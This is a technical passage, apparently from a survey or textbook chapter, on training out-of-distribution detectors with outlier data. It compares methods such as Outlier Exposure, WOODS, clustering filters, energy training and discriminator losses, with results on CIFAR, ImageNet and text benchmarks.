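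Concentrating on the closest outliers can also make a detector worse at recognizing distant ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, the detector improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse at detecting noise. A training set with both close and distant outliers is therefore safer if the developers do not know which outliers the system will encounter.

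### Size, overlap and validation

A broad outlier set can be fairly small. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their networks only briefly, so they often used about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. They found that 50,000 images worked almost as well.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" removed images that also appeared in CIFAR from its outlier set. For its experiments on larger photographs, it removed the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. These steps kept the training outliers separate from the in-distribution data and the test outliers. But removing copies does not remove different photographs of the same categories. A classifier learning to recognise dogs will receive contradictory training if the outlier set contains other photographs of dogs.

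Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) show how common this overlap is in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They searched several test sets for categories that matched an ID class, and then for individual images containing ID objects, because a photograph labelled as one object can also show another. Of the 10,000 test images in Tiny ImageNet, 1,207 belonged with the ID classes of CIFAR-10 and 2,502 with those of CIFAR-100. In LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the numbers were 2 and 2,429. An outlier set that is clean for one classifier may therefore need thorough filtering for another.

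Developers also need outliers to choose settings such as the weight of the outlier loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used kinds of outlier that appeared in neither training nor testing, including uniform noise, averages of two ID images, images with inverted colours, and images cut into 16 squares and reassembled in a different order. Such outliers are easy to make, but results on them may not show how well a detector handles a new category of object.

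Holding back whole categories or sources of outliers for testing is more informative than holding back random examples. Random examples share the file format, image processing and subject matter of the training outliers, so a detector can perform well on them without learning anything that applies to other kinds of outliers.

### Shortcut cues

A shortcut cue is an easily detected difference between two datasets that is unrelated to the difference the developers care about. For example, if all ID text is in lower case and the outliers contain capitals, a network can separate them without learning anything about their subject. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outlier text to resemble the ID text more closely. They suggest that easy cues in the unprocessed text had let the network meet its training objective in unintended ways.

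Image datasets differ in the cameras, crops and resizing methods their creators used. Yang and colleagues tested three detectors with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution (ID) data and Tiny ImageNet as outliers. When the researchers counted every Tiny ImageNet image as an outlier, the detectors wrongly accepted between 0.01% and 1.56% of the outliers at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs. When they moved the Tiny ImageNet images of CIFAR-10 categories, such as Tiny ImageNet's six dog breeds, to the ID group, the error rates rose to between 50.6% and 68.6%.

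We would expect a large rise if a detector recognised only which dataset an image comes from. The new ID group contains 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, and the detector must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. After accepting all of CIFAR-10, it still has to accept 647 of the 1,207 other ID images, or 54%. It cannot tell these from the real outliers in Tiny ImageNet, so it accepts about 54% of those as well. The measured error rates are close to this figure or worse, which suggests that the nearly perfect original results depended heavily on the source of the images.

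At least one of the three detectors was trained without outliers, so shortcuts can also affect unsupervised detection. But training on a single outlier dataset directly rewards a network for finding them. Collecting ID inputs and outliers with the same equipment and processing them the same way removes many of these shortcuts.

### Pools that contain ID inputs

An unlabelled pool gathered by a deployed system avoids some of these differences, since its ID inputs and outliers arrive through the same channel. Let $\pi$ be the unknown share of outliers in the pool. A binary classifier trained to separate labelled ID data from the whole pool ranks inputs by the ratio of the ID density to the pool density. In terms of the density ratio $r(x)$, this equals

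$$\frac{p(x|i)}{(1-\pi)\,p(x|i) + \pi\,p(x|o)} = \frac{r(x)}{(1-\pi)\,r(x) + \pi}.$$

The result still rises with $r(x)$, so contamination leaves the optimal ranking unchanged. But it makes the differences between values much smaller. If 10% of the pool are outliers, inputs with density ratios of 1 and 10 get values of 1.00 and 1.10. With limited data, training errors can easily hide such a small difference.

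Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose WOODS, which trains the detector to accept as few inputs from the pool as possible while still accepting at least 95% of the labelled ID data. This doesn't require identifying which pool inputs are outliers. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 100 outliers. A detector that accepts 95% of the ID inputs accepts 855 of them, so if it accepts 900 inputs in total, 45 must be outliers. If it continues to accept 855 ID inputs, it can lower the total only by rejecting more outliers. WOODS also limits the classification loss on ID data to twice that of the original classifier.

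In practice, WOODS replaces the counts of accepted and rejected inputs with smooth functions of the energy score, and increases the penalty whenever training violates a condition. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-class version, that the solution approaches the one that clean outliers would give. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of outliers in the pool, so it is ten times larger at 5% than at 50%.

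They tested this on CIFAR-100, mixing ID images with 300K Random Images in different proportions. The figures below are FPR95 (here, the share of outliers wrongly accepted), averaged over five test sets that were not in the pool. Energy training is the two-margin method described earlier.

| Outliers in the pool | Outlier Exposure | Energy training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
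| 10% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 20% | 64.7% | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% |

WOODS has a clear advantage when most of the pool is ID, but none when the outliers are already clean. The kind of outlier in the pool mattered even more than the method. When outliers made up 10% of the pool, WOODS missed 71.7% of house numbers if the outliers were random web images and 0.5% if they were also house numbers. Outlier Exposure missed 79.6% and 1.6% in the same two cases.

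These results may overstate performance in real use, because the researchers took some of their validation data from the clean outliers, which the owner of an unlabelled pool would not have. The pools are also artificial. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) builds a similar pool for a plant-disease classifier by mixing unlabelled plant images with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet-1K classes. A real pool might contain unfamiliar plant diseases, which would be much harder to separate from the other plant images.

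**Filtering the pool.** The alternative is to identify the ID inputs and remove them. Yang and colleagues do this with a clustering method called unsupervised dual grouping (UDG). On each pass through the data, UDG uses the network's features to sort all labelled and unlabelled images into groups (1,000 for CIFAR-10). If more than 80% of a group consists of labelled examples from one class, UDG gives that class label to the group's unlabelled images. A group with 50 labelled dogs and 10 unlabelled images would add 10 images labelled as dogs to the training data. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers. The features improve during training, so later passes can correct earlier mistakes.

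Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the pool. Without filtering, Outlier Exposure reduced the share of outliers accepted by 7.7 percentage points compared with a standard classifier, but classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They attribute this loss to ID images in the pool, which the network was trained to treat as belonging to no class. Adding the filter cut the share of outliers accepted from 50.5% to 40.9%. The full method also trains the network to predict each image's group, which lowered that share to 36.2% and raised accuracy to 92.9%.

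A clustering filter has to classify every unlabelled image as ID or as an outlier, including those it cannot place reliably. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the uncertain images out of training. They first train a network on labelled data for 30 passes and record the energy scores of those data. An unlabelled image becomes an ID example if it looks more typical than 90% of the labelled images. For CIFAR-10, it becomes an outlier if it looks less typical than 70% of them. The method leaves out everything in between until the next pass, when it sorts the pool again. It then trains the network again on the final selection.

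The results below again show the share of outliers accepted, averaged over six test sets. ET-OOD is another method that filters by clustering.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure, unfiltered pool | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| Predictive sample assignment | 13.1% | 60.4% |

Without the discard set, the share for CIFAR-10 rose from 13.1% to 20.5%, so leaving out uncertain images helps. But part of the advantage over UDG comes from other changes in training. Even a standard classifier trained without outliers accepted only 46.0% in Peng and colleagues' experiments, compared with about 58% in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

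The method also depends on its thresholds. With the ID threshold at 90%, results were stable for outlier thresholds between the 10th and 30th percentiles of the labelled data. Lowering the ID threshold to 60% while keeping the outlier threshold at the 10th percentile raised the share of outliers accepted to 85.3%, probably because many outliers then entered training with ID labels. A developer without labelled outliers would struggle to notice this failure.

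*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) introduces SAL (Separate And Learn), a method with a theoretical guarantee for filtering. SAL calculates how each unlabelled input would change the weights of a classifier trained on ID data. It selects inputs whose effect differs strongly from the ID average as candidate outliers, then trains a binary classifier to separate them from the labelled ID data. The paper proves bounds on the errors of both steps. Under its assumptions, the filter makes few mistakes, so a classifier trained on the filtered outliers generalises to new inputs. The guarantee covers only outliers like those in the unlabelled pool, not new kinds that appear later.

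### Small sets of labelled anomalies

Labelled anomalies need no filtering, but a small set may represent only one kind of fault. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier of coloured digits that had seen only blue anomalies during training learned to treat blue itself as anomalous. The researchers then used a generator to try to make anomalies look normal. This worked for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggests that the classifier had not learned what made those digits abnormal.

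Such a set can also make a detector worse than one trained on normal data alone. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that the effect depends on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal data. Training on anomalies that resemble the normal data improves detection of similar anomalies but can greatly reduce detection of different ones. Training on anomalies unlike the normal data is more likely to help overall. According to the paper, this happens because a model has to change its scores substantially to reject anomalies close to the normal data, and these changes affect other regions unevenly.

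The generated near-OOD images covered the surroundings of many ID classes, whereas a few similar anomalies cover only one part of the boundary. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

A narrow outlier set had a similar but smaller effect in work on time series. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) trained on one kind of outlier and tested on another. Their far-OOD tests used different types of signal from the ID data, while the training outliers came from a small set of signals of the same type as the ID data. On the UEA archive, a collection of datasets with several measurements at each time step, training on these outliers raised the share of far-OOD inputs accepted as ID from 3.3% to 4.2%.

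Results worsened only for a group of less common signal types, where the share accepted rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. They improved slightly for all five main types, including motion and heart recordings. Adding blended training examples to increase variety reduced the overall share accepted to 3.0%. Because an average does not show which types got worse, developers with few anomalies to train on should compare the detector with one trained without them, separately for each kind of test outlier.

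### Signs that the outlier set is wrong

- The loss on training outliers falls almost to zero within a few passes, but detection of other outliers does not improve. The network has probably found a shortcut cue.
- The detector rejects ID categories when the images come from another dataset. It may have learned to recognise the source of an image instead of its content.
- Classification accuracy on ID data drops after outlier training. The outlier set may contain ID inputs.
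- Detection is nearly perfect on held-back examples of the training outliers but poor on new kinds. The set is too narrow, or all of it shares the same cue.
- More images make no difference, but more categories do. The set needs greater breadth.
- Far-OOD detection improves while near-OOD detection stays the same. The training outliers may be too far from the ID data.
- Some kinds of outlier become harder to detect than they were without outlier training. The labelled anomalies are probably biased towards other kinds.
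- Small changes to a filter's thresholds produce large changes in the results. The filter may be giving ID labels to outliers.

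## Choosing the training objective

Once developers have a set of outliers, they must choose a loss for training the network on them. The five main options are a separate binary discriminator, a background class, the uniform-output loss of Outlier Exposure, energy training with two margins, and a discriminator that shares its network with the classifier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these options, the differences between them were much smaller than the gap between any of them and a classifier trained without outliers. The choice still affects classification accuracy, the data a developer can use, and which kinds of outlier the detector misses.

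### The five objectives

All five use a batch of ID examples and a batch of outliers at each training step. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}$ are averages over these two batches, $y$ is the correct class of an ID example, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

**Separate discriminator.** A second network, independent of the classifier, has a single output $q(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is ID. Its loss is

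$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log q(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log(1-q(x))],$$

and the outlier score is $1-q(x)$. Training needs no class labels and leaves the classifier alone, so classification accuracy cannot fall. The typical sign of failure is a discriminator that detects new examples of its training outliers perfectly but does worse on near-OOD inputs than the classifier's own confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 with outliers from OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million photographs. It caught practically all of the OpenImages test photographs, yet it missed 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images. The confidence of a plain classifier missed 60.4%.

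**Background class.** Every outlier has the label $K+1$, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy over all $K+1$ outputs:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_y(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p_{K+1}(x)].$$

At test time, the outlier score is either the background probability (the score $s_1$ derived earlier, with its sign reversed) or the negative of the largest ID class probability ($s_2$). Developers should compute both on validation data. If the background probability works well on far-OOD inputs but poorly on near-OOD ones, the network has learned little beyond what the training outliers look like, and $s_2$ is the safer score.

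**Outlier Exposure.** The loss on outliers is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and a uniform distribution:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_y(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big].$$

If a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the outlier loss is 4.15. A uniform prediction gives the minimum loss, which is $\log 10$, or 2.30, so the loss can't approach zero. The usual OOD score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability. A sign of failure specific to this method is that the detector rejects ID inputs whose class is unclear, such as the common side of a euro coin when the classes are issuing countries.

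**Energy training.** The two-margin penalty described earlier is added to the classification loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_y(x)] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big).$$

Developers usually fine-tune a trained classifier, then use the energy $E(x)$ as the score. The margins have to suit the energies the network already produces. If nearly all ID inputs already have energies below $m_{\text{in}}$ and nearly all outliers have energies above $m_{\text{out}}$, the penalty is close to zero and fine-tuning changes little. If the margins are far from the existing energies, the squared penalty can dominate the classification loss and reduce accuracy.

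**Shared discriminator.** One network has $K$ class outputs and a separate discriminator output. Its loss is the sum of the discriminator's loss and the normal classification loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log q(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log(1-q(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_y(x)].$$

Training a discriminator alongside the classifier resembles adding a background class, but the discriminator output is not part of the softmax over the classes. The two tasks affect each other only through the layers they share. The recommended outlier score is $-q(x)\max_k p_k(x)$, which again corresponds to $s_2$. An input with $q(x) = 0.9$ and a top class probability of 0.5 gets a score of −0.45. If the discriminator alone performs much worse than this combination, the training outliers probably cover too narrow a range.

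### The original Outlier Exposure results

In the 2018 experiments that introduced Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with the uniform-output loss, for ten passes through the data in most image experiments and two in the text experiments. They used the maximum softmax probability as the score both before and after fine-tuning. The error in the table is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers in the image experiments and 90% in the text experiments, averaged over eight to ten kinds of test outlier.

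| ID data | Error before | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
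| TREC (questions) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The averages combine easy and hard cases. Several image tests use noise or artificial shapes, while the improvement on near-OOD images was sometimes close to zero, as in the test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10. In the text tests, one set of outliers for the film-review classifier consisted of film reviews from IMDB, and Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on them from 54.3% to 85.9%. Most benchmarks define OOD semantically, and under that definition a review from another website is a legitimate input, so part of this improvement comes from rejecting text the classifier ought to handle.

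Hendrycks and colleagues also found a better score for networks trained this way. The maximum softmax probability uses only one class, but the training loss pushes the probabilities of all classes towards $1/K$ for outliers. Suppose a four-class network predicts 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for one input and 0.4, 0.4, 0.19 and 0.01 for another. The maximum is 0.4 in both cases, but the second prediction gives one class almost no probability, unlike the outputs the network was trained to produce for outliers. The cross-entropy from the uniform distribution separates the two predictions, at 1.44 for the first and 2.02 for the second. Using its negative as the outlier score lowered the error from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, without any further training. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the error fell from 9.5% to 9.0%.

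The loss also makes a classifier's probabilities better calibrated when some inputs are OOD. Predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and any prediction on an outlier counts as wrong. With equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and outliers, Outlier Exposure reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the root-mean-square calibration error) from 19.4% to 9.3%. The remaining gap arises partly because the top probability of a ten-class network cannot fall below 10%. Rescaling the confidence so that 10% becomes zero reduced the error to 6.7%.

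### A controlled comparison

It is hard to tell which loss is best by comparing results across papers, because the papers also differ in architecture, training time and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of these differences by training a 40-layer Wide ResNet with each loss for 100 epochs, using the same schedule, image augmentation and outliers (OpenImages). The exception was energy training, which they applied to the already trained plain classifier for ten epochs, so its results are less directly comparable.

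The figures below are FPR95, here the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The mean covers seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, none used in training.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100: mean | House numbers | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
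| Energy training | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 92.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| Background class, $s_1$ | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Background class, $s_2$ | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Shared discriminator, $s_1$ | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 10.8% | 95.3% |
| Shared discriminator, $s_2$ | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 37.3% | 82.7% |

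On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure, the background class with $s_2$ and the shared discriminator with $s_2$ are within 1.3 percentage points of each other. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the training five times from different random starting points, the averages were 15.5%, 16.0% and 16.3%, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6 points. A developer could reasonably choose any of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues had found classifiers with a reject class less competitive than Outlier Exposure, but there is no sign of that here when the score includes the class probabilities.

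The order changes on CIFAR-100, where the two $s_1$ scores, which ignore the class probabilities, have the lowest mean error. This is because of their results on house numbers. With the background class, $s_1$ misses a smaller share of house numbers than $s_2$ does (by 25 percentage points), but a larger share of CIFAR-10 images (by 9 points). By average AUROC, however, $s_2$ beats $s_1$ for both the background class (90.5% against 88.4%) and the shared discriminator (90.7% against 84.6%). The shared discriminator alone has an AUROC of 47.8% on CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than guessing, because it has learned to recognise CIFAR-like pictures, including those in CIFAR-10.

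These outliers helped little with near-OOD inputs, as the columns for the other CIFAR dataset show. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, every method in the table missed more CIFAR-10 images than the plain classifier did. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the best method reduced the misses on CIFAR-100 only from 60.4% to 54.1%. The large improvements in the means come from house numbers, faces, classroom photographs and noise. Most of the outlier-trained detectors caught nearly all of the classroom photographs and noise images, so half of the tests in the CIFAR-100 average hardly distinguish the methods.

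Changing the outliers had a larger effect than changing the loss. With 80 Million Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, the mean error on CIFAR-10 fell to between 7.4% and 9.0% for the same group of methods, and the share of CIFAR-100 images missed fell to between 24% and 30%. The test sets and augmentation also differed somewhat, and some of the networks were the originals published with each method, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. CIFAR's creators took its images from 80 Million Tiny Images, so those outliers closely match the ID data in source and processing even after the CIFAR images are removed.

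The opposite extreme is a narrow and distant outlier set. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 detectors with only house numbers as outliers. Both the background class and the shared discriminator detected house numbers perfectly, but the shared discriminator alone had an average AUROC of 58.5% on other outliers. Multiplying its output by the class probabilities raised this to 90.2%. The same change raised the background class's average from 83.6% to 89.6%. The strongest practical argument for $s_2$ is that the class probabilities still provide a detector about as good as an ordinary classifier when the training outliers are useless.

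A third setting used larger photographs, with nine broad groups of ImageNet animals as ID data and the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. Mean FPR95 fell from 36.7% for a plain classifier to 4.3% with Outlier Exposure, 4.8% with a background class and 2.6% with the shared discriminator, the last two scored with $s_2$. Most of the difference came from one test set, photographs of flowers. Outlier Exposure had the highest AUROC by a small margin. Averaged over all five combinations of ID data and broad outliers, FPR95 was 19.5%, 19.6% and 18.4% for the three methods respectively, compared with 60.8% for the plain classifier.

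### Sharing a network between the two tasks

A developer with a working classifier may prefer to leave it alone and train a separate discriminator. To test how this affects detection, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two tasks once in separate networks and once in a shared one. They combined the two outputs with $s_3$, which gave nearly the same results as $s_2$ in these experiments. The figures are mean FPR95.

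| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate discriminator alone | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Shared discriminator alone | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Separate discriminator and plain classifier | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| Shared discriminator and its own classifier | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| Shared discriminator and plain classifier | 16.0% | 33.4% |

Sharing a network between the discriminator and the classifier improved the combined detector by more than five points on CIFAR-10 and almost nine on CIFAR-100. The detector in the last row pairs the shared network's discriminator with class probabilities from a classifier trained without outliers. It performs as well as the fully shared pair, so the benefit comes mainly through the discriminator. Learning to tell the ID classes apart gives the network features that describe an image's content, and the discriminator can use these instead of superficial differences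 between the datasets.

Sharing a network with the discriminator also somewhat improved the classifier's own outlier detection. On CIFAR-10, the shared network's class probabilities, used without the discriminator, had a mean FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for the plain classifier, even though the classification loss included no outliers. The effect was unreliable on CIFAR-100. The shared network's mean FPR95 there was 67.2% in the main experiment, compared with 67.6% for the plain classifier, but it averaged 56.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

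Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried a related design. They took a classifier with an extra output that estimates how confident the network should be, and trained that output to give low values on outliers. On CIFAR-10, the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged fell from 38.7% to 20.8%.

A discriminator, shared or separate, can learn from ID examples without class labels. Outlier Exposure and a background class cannot use unlabelled ID examples directly, because their losses require a correct class for every ID example. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the benefit of using them by keeping the labels of only every tenth CIFAR-10 image. Outlier Exposure could use only the labelled tenth and reached 72.5% classification accuracy and a mean FPR95 of 86.4%. The shared network also trained its discriminator on the unlabelled images and reached 86.7% and 29.7%. On CIFAR-100, the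 shared network had an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 38.1% for Outlier Exposure, and an error with $s_2$ of 70.8%, compared with 80.4%.

In that last case the discriminator alone did even better, with an error of 54.9%. A classifier that is right only half the time gives poor class probabilities, and multiplying by them adds noise to the score. The recommendation to use $s_2$ therefore assumes a reasonably accurate classifier.

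### Weight, schedule and accuracy

**The weight $\lambda$.** Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values so that classification accuracy hardly changed. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 1.0 in their main experiments and then tried other values. The table gives their results for Outlier Exposure, again as the share of outliers accepted.

| $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10: mean | CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100: mean | House numbers |
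|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 70.3% |
| 0.25 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 60.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 53.1% |
| 1.0 | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 47.4% |
| 2.0 | 16.0% | 56.0% | 33.3% | 37.0% |

On CIFAR-100, a detector trained with too small a weight misses many house numbers and noise images that it would otherwise catch. On CIFAR-10 the mean barely changes, but there is a trade-off, because the detector misses steadily more CIFAR-100 images as the weight rises, from 48.4% to 56.0%. These are single runs, but repeated runs at a weight of 1.0 differed by only about 0.6 points on this test, so the increase is probably not due to chance. More weight on the training outliers seems to make the detector more specific to them. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider 1.0 a sensible default. Smaller values are also worth trying for a developer who mainly expects near-OOD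 inputs.

Values of the weight $\lambda$ are not comparable between losses. In a discriminator, $\lambda$ acts like the number of outliers per ID example. In energy training, it weights the whole energy penalty, including the part that applies to ID inputs, relative to the classification loss.

**Fine-tuning or training from scratch.** Fine-tuning takes little compute, so Hendrycks and colleagues used it in their main experiments, but it usually gives a weaker detector than training from scratch. Their plain CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 5.16% of ID images and had an FPR95 of 34.9%. Fine-tuning with outliers changed these figures to 5.27% and 9.5%, while training with outliers from the beginning gave 4.26% and 6.2%. Training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory, since each step processes two batches throughout training. Fine-tuning makes sense for a first test of whether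 an outlier set is useful, or when retraining the classifier would take too much compute.

**Classification accuracy.** Outlier training can raise or lower accuracy on ID data. With 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, Outlier Exposure raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.8% to 95.7%. With OpenImages, accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for the plain classifier. The shared discriminator and the background class matched or slightly exceeded the plain classifier on both CIFAR datasets. Energy training lowered accuracy most clearly, from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. Short fine-tuning or unsuitable margins may partly explain this drop, because the energy-trained networks published by Liu and colleagues are slightly more accurate than a plain classifier on CIFAR-10 (95.2% against 94.8%) and only slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100 (75.7% against 76.0%).

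Changes in ID accuracy of less than a point are common and probably harmless. A larger drop suggests that the weight on the outlier loss is too high, the margins are wrong or the outlier set contains ID inputs. Developers should also measure accuracy on ID inputs with altered appearance, because Li and colleagues found drops of more than ten percent on such inputs.

### Outliers with their own categories

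A background class treats all outliers as one category, but sometimes the outliers have more specific labels. A hospital's archive, for example, may contain photographs of rare skin diseases labeled with their diagnoses, but too few of each disease for the classifier to learn to diagnose it reliably. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy and colleagues developed hierarchical outlier detection for this situation, which arose with the skin-disease classifier described earlier.

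The network has one output for each outlier disease in addition to its $K$ ID outputs, with a softmax over all of them. At test time, the outlier score is the total probability of the outlier diseases. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, this was a large improvement over treating the outliers as one class. Roy and colleagues gained a little more by adding a coarse loss, which depends only on the total probabilities of the ID diseases and of the outlier diseases.

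Suppose the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.5 for its correct disease, 0.4 for another outlier disease and 0.1 for all ID diseases together. The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, mostly because the probability is split between two outlier diseases. The coarse loss is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11, because it uses the total probability of the outlier diseases. Combining the two losses still trains the network to recognize individual diseases, but puts extra weight on separating outliers from ID images, which is the distinction that matters for rejection.

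With unlimited data, the extra labels would make no difference to this score, because the probabilities of the outlier diseases would add up to $1 - p(i|x)$, the same value a single background output would converge to. The advantage must therefore come from learning with limited data, as it did when the discriminator shared a network with the classifier. A single background output has to respond to every kind of outlier, while separate outputs can each respond to one disease. Learning to distinguish the diseases also gives the network more detailed features, and an unseen disease may share some of these with a known outlier disease.

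The method needs category labels for the outliers, which a random collection of web images does not have. It is also less likely to help if the labelled categories have nothing in common with the outliers that appear after deployment.

### Changes to the loss in 2026

*AOE*, a recent modification of Outlier Exposure, bases its training method on its theoretical argument against uniform labels, described earlier. The method adds one trainable number, the temperature $T$, and uses the network's own softened prediction, $p_T$, as the target for each outlier. The outlier loss has two parts, one that pulls $p_T$ towards the uniform distribution and one that pulls the network's actual prediction towards $p_T$. A photograph of a school bus then keeps a somewhat higher probability for "truck" than for "cat", while a photograph of an apron gets a nearly uniform target.

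The network and the temperature $T$ can be trained jointly or in alternation. Alternating training first adjusts $T$ to make $p_T$ more uniform, then holds the target fixed while updating the network. In both cases, $T$ stays between 1 and 10 and is used only during training, so it adds no computation to detection.

The target changes with the prediction. If two logits differ by 2 and $T$ is 2, the target corresponds to a difference of 1. Once the network reaches that, the next target corresponds to a difference of 0.5. By itself, this process would end at a uniform prediction, as Outlier Exposure does, but it approaches that point more gradually, so the classification loss has more influence on where the network settles.

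*AOE* reports the following results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with the maximum softmax probability as the score. The figures are again the share of outliers accepted, averaged over several test sets and training runs. The background-class column shows results for OCL, a recent method, and the AOE column shows results for joint training.

| ID data and test outliers | No outliers | Outlier Exposure | Background class | AOE |
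|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% | 33.1% |

AOE has the lowest error in every row, and its classification accuracy is slightly higher than Outlier Exposure's on all three datasets. Most of the gains are between one and three points. The exception is far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where the error falls by 8.7 points, but this depends heavily on the network. With a Wide ResNet, the error is 36.3% for Outlier Exposure and 35.0% for AOE.

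It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving relations such as the one between buses and trucks. As a control, the experiments included random soft labels, which contain no information about the outlier. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, these lowered the error from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10, they helped slightly with near-OOD inputs but made far-OOD detection worse than plain Outlier Exposure. Avoiding a strictly uniform target may therefore explain part of the benefit. According to the paper, AOE's advantage over Outlier Exposure also shrinks when the outliers have little in common with any ID class, because the softened targets become almost uniform.

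Unlike the controlled comparison, the table shows outlier training nearly halving the error for CIFAR-100 on near-OOD inputs and barely changing it on far-OOD inputs. The choice of outliers probably explains this. The CIFAR networks trained on outliers from Tiny ImageNet-597, which shares no categories with the test sets but comes from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The far-OOD tests use digits, textures and scenes. The benefit of outlier training seems to depend more on how close the test inputs are to the training outliers than on how close they are to the ID data, which is what "near" refers to.

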